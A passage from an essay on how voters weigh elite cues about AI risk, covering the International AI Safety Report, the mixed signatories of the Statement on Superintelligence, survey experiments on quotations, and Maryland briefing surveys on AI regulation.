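The *International AI Safety Report* is meant to show governments what researchers know about advanced AI and where they disagree. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel. A second edition followed in February 2026. The report reviews evidence on what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work, but makes no policy recommendations.

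It therefore offers expert knowledge without telling readers how much risk to accept. Contributors who disagree can also challenge one another's wording before publication, which provides a form of verification. The first edition reports that some experts find it implausible that people might lose control of AI, others think it likely, and others think it has a modest chance but deserves attention because the harm would be so great.

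An honest account of expert disagreement is hard to use as a cue. It may be enough for a voter who would accept no more than a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, but her neighbour, whose threshold is 20 per cent, needs to know how many experts hold each view and why. He could learn more from a list of claims that both worried and unworried experts accept. For instance, if Hinton and LeCun agreed that a particular safeguard had failed a test, he could believe that without deciding which of them to trust about extinction.

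Few voters will read a report of about 300 pages, so most people who hear of it will hear what a journalist or politician chose to mention. A sceptic may also discount it because Bengio is well known for his own warnings, and governments could nominate advisers who suit them. No experiment seems to have tested whether its findings change what the public believes. The climate case is not encouraging, because American voters divided by party on climate change even as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change summarised the science for governments from 1988 onwards.

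### What a mixed list of names adds

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, takes the opposite approach, with a short demand and many signatories. It calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed it. So did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Other signatories included the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

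In principle, signatures from both Bannon and Rice are better evidence than a signature from only one of them. Suppose a voter thinks a proposal is equally likely to be good or bad for her, and that each of them would sign a good one 60 per cent of the time and a bad one 30 per cent. One signature should raise her confidence that the proposal is good to 67 per cent. If their mistakes would have unrelated causes, a second signature should raise it to 80 per cent. But if the same thing would lead both of them to sign a bad proposal, such as a shared dislike of technology companies, the second signature should leave her confidence at 67 per cent.

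A second Republican strategist would probably have much the same reasons as Bannon, so a politically mixed pair is usually worth more than a pair from one party. A mixed pair also gives more people someone who shares their interests. In pandemic experiments by Alexandra Flores and her colleagues, policies from a coalition of both sides won wider support than policies from one side's politicians. But the participants learned only that both sides were involved, whereas a Republican who reads a list of names may notice Rice and read no further.

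The variety of a statement's signatories is better evidence for it than their number. If one in 20 prominent people would sign a bad statement, organisers who ask 1,000 can expect 50 signatures. Readers see who signed but not who refused, and they would learn more if organisers published both.

The signatories may not agree about the facts either. The statement's introduction mentions worries ranging from the loss of jobs and freedom to human extinction, so one person may have signed to protect workers and another to prevent a catastrophe. Bannon's signature is some evidence of how a populist conservative weighs the dangers, but hardly independent evidence of whether engineers could control superintelligence, because he would have had to learn that from people like Hinton. The list can make a ban look acceptable to both parties without making anyone's estimate of the risk more accurate.

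### The Pope's words without his name

A religious leader might reach people who distrust politicians and scientists. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. From this summary alone, a reader might conclude that Americans would rather follow the Pope than Andreessen on AI.

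But respondents did not see the speakers' names. According to the full report by the Institute for Family Studies, its researchers removed them to avoid biasing people's reactions, and showed the quotations in random order. Sixty per cent of voters agreed with Leo's statement, 44 per cent with Hawley's, 38 per cent with Sam Altman's, 35 per cent with one by David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, and 32 per cent with Andreessen's.

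The test therefore measured the appeal of the words and can't show whether the speakers work as cues. The words were also very different. Leo asked people who build AI to develop moral discernment and to make systems that reflect justice and reverence for life, which few people would oppose. Andreessen called AI possibly the best thing our civilization has ever created. To measure the effect of the Pope's name, researchers would have to show everyone the same sentence and tell only a randomly chosen group that Leo wrote it.

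In a separate experiment, the institute did vary a party label, asking people whether they would be more or less likely to vote for a Republican or Democratic candidate who took a given position on AI. Trump voters in strongly Republican states turned against Republican candidates who wanted to block state AI laws, while those in strongly Democratic states favoured such candidates. This suggests a party label doesn't always protect a candidate with an unpopular AI policy. The experiment can't show whether a Republican's support would make the policy itself more popular, because it asked only about the candidate.

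### Briefing people instead

Another possibility is to inform people directly, so that they need cues less. In the summer of 2025, researchers at the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults, who read a briefing on AI, judged arguments for and against several proposals, and then gave their decisions (*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Experts from both sides of the debate reviewed the material.

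The first proposal would make AI systems pass a test before anyone could use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan. People read five arguments for it and five against. Between 77 and 84 per cent found each supporting argument convincing, and between 59 and 69 per cent found each opposing one convincing, which means many people saw merit in both sides. In the end, 79 per cent favoured the proposal, with support from 84 per cent of Republicans and 81 per cent of Democrats.

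The briefing may not have caused this agreement. The survey had no comparison group that went without a briefing, and a national survey in February 2026 got similar answers. Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds* (2026), which covers the later survey, mentions briefings only when it describes earlier research. The table compares support for five proposals that appeared in both surveys. Deepfakes are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI.

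| Proposal | 2025, after a briefing | 2026, no briefing mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Test AI before anyone uses it for important decisions | 79% | 78% |
| Let the government audit such AI once it is in use | 78% | 74% |
| Require labels on deepfakes | 80% | 86% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% | 82% |
| Seek a treaty against weapons that fire without a human command | 74% | 79% |

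If the 2026 respondents did answer without a briefing, people reached much the same conclusions with or without one. The briefing may have changed few minds, or it may have moved similar numbers of people in each direction. The questions were fairly easy, since few people want unlabelled fakes. The proposals also came without party names, which may be why Republicans and Democrats gave such similar answers in both years.

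A ban on superintelligence would be a better test of what a briefing can do. In the questionnaire published as *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Program for Public Consultation told respondents that some experts fear AI could escape human control and that others think this is exaggerated. It said it would return to such long-term concerns, but it never asked about a proposal to restrict superintelligence. The 2026 survey came closer, as 77 per cent favoured an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs, though such a treaty need not ban anything.

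Briefings also take time. This one took about 20 minutes, and participants received cash or something similar. If all of America's roughly 240 million eligible voters took it, they would spend 80 million hours on a handful of proposals. By Anthony Downs's reasoning, few would take it unpaid. A cue takes seconds, so most voters will keep using cues even if briefings work better.

### Do the designers become elites?

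People have to pick a panel's witnesses, write the briefing and decide whose name goes at the top of a list. These people become elites themselves, because the public relies on their choices but can't check most of them. They may also be harder to hold to account than politicians, since nobody elected them and they present themselves as neutral.

The Maryland surveys show how much a reasonable design choice can matter. The researchers announced that Republicans and Democrats agreed on 106 policies, but they had chosen policies that had already won support from both parties in earlier surveys. That is a fair way to find out whether agreement extends to competitive districts, but a poor way to find out how often the parties' supporters agree, because it leaves out the questions most likely to divide them. The 2025 questionnaire also put an argument in favour first on every proposal that had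 arguments. In Jackson County, readers rated the arguments against the measure as stronger when those came first.

Evaluators can have a stake too. John Gastil, who has led much of the research on Oregon's panels, proposed the idea behind them in a book in 2000. His team has published many unflattering details, including the Colorado figures that make the panel's statement look unnecessary. Even so, voters would have more reason to trust the findings if someone with a smaller stake in the idea repeated the work.

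Defenders of these institutions can reply that voters will depend on elites anyway. Without the panel's page, Oregon voters would still hear from campaigns, which also choose what to include and have no duty to present the other side's case. The Maryland team published its whole questionnaire, so anyone can object to the order of the arguments, whereas nobody outside an AI company can inspect the drafts of its advertisements.

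Openness helps only if somebody checks, but it lets critics test whether a designer's choices affect the result by reversing the arguments, inviting different witnesses or drawing another panel. Suppose a group trusted by AI companies and a group that wants to ban superintelligence each ran a citizen panel on the same bill, with its own witnesses and briefing. If both panels rejected the bill by wide margins, a voter could be fairly confident that neither organiser had produced the result by choosing the evidence. She would know not to trust either panel if each agreed with its organiser.
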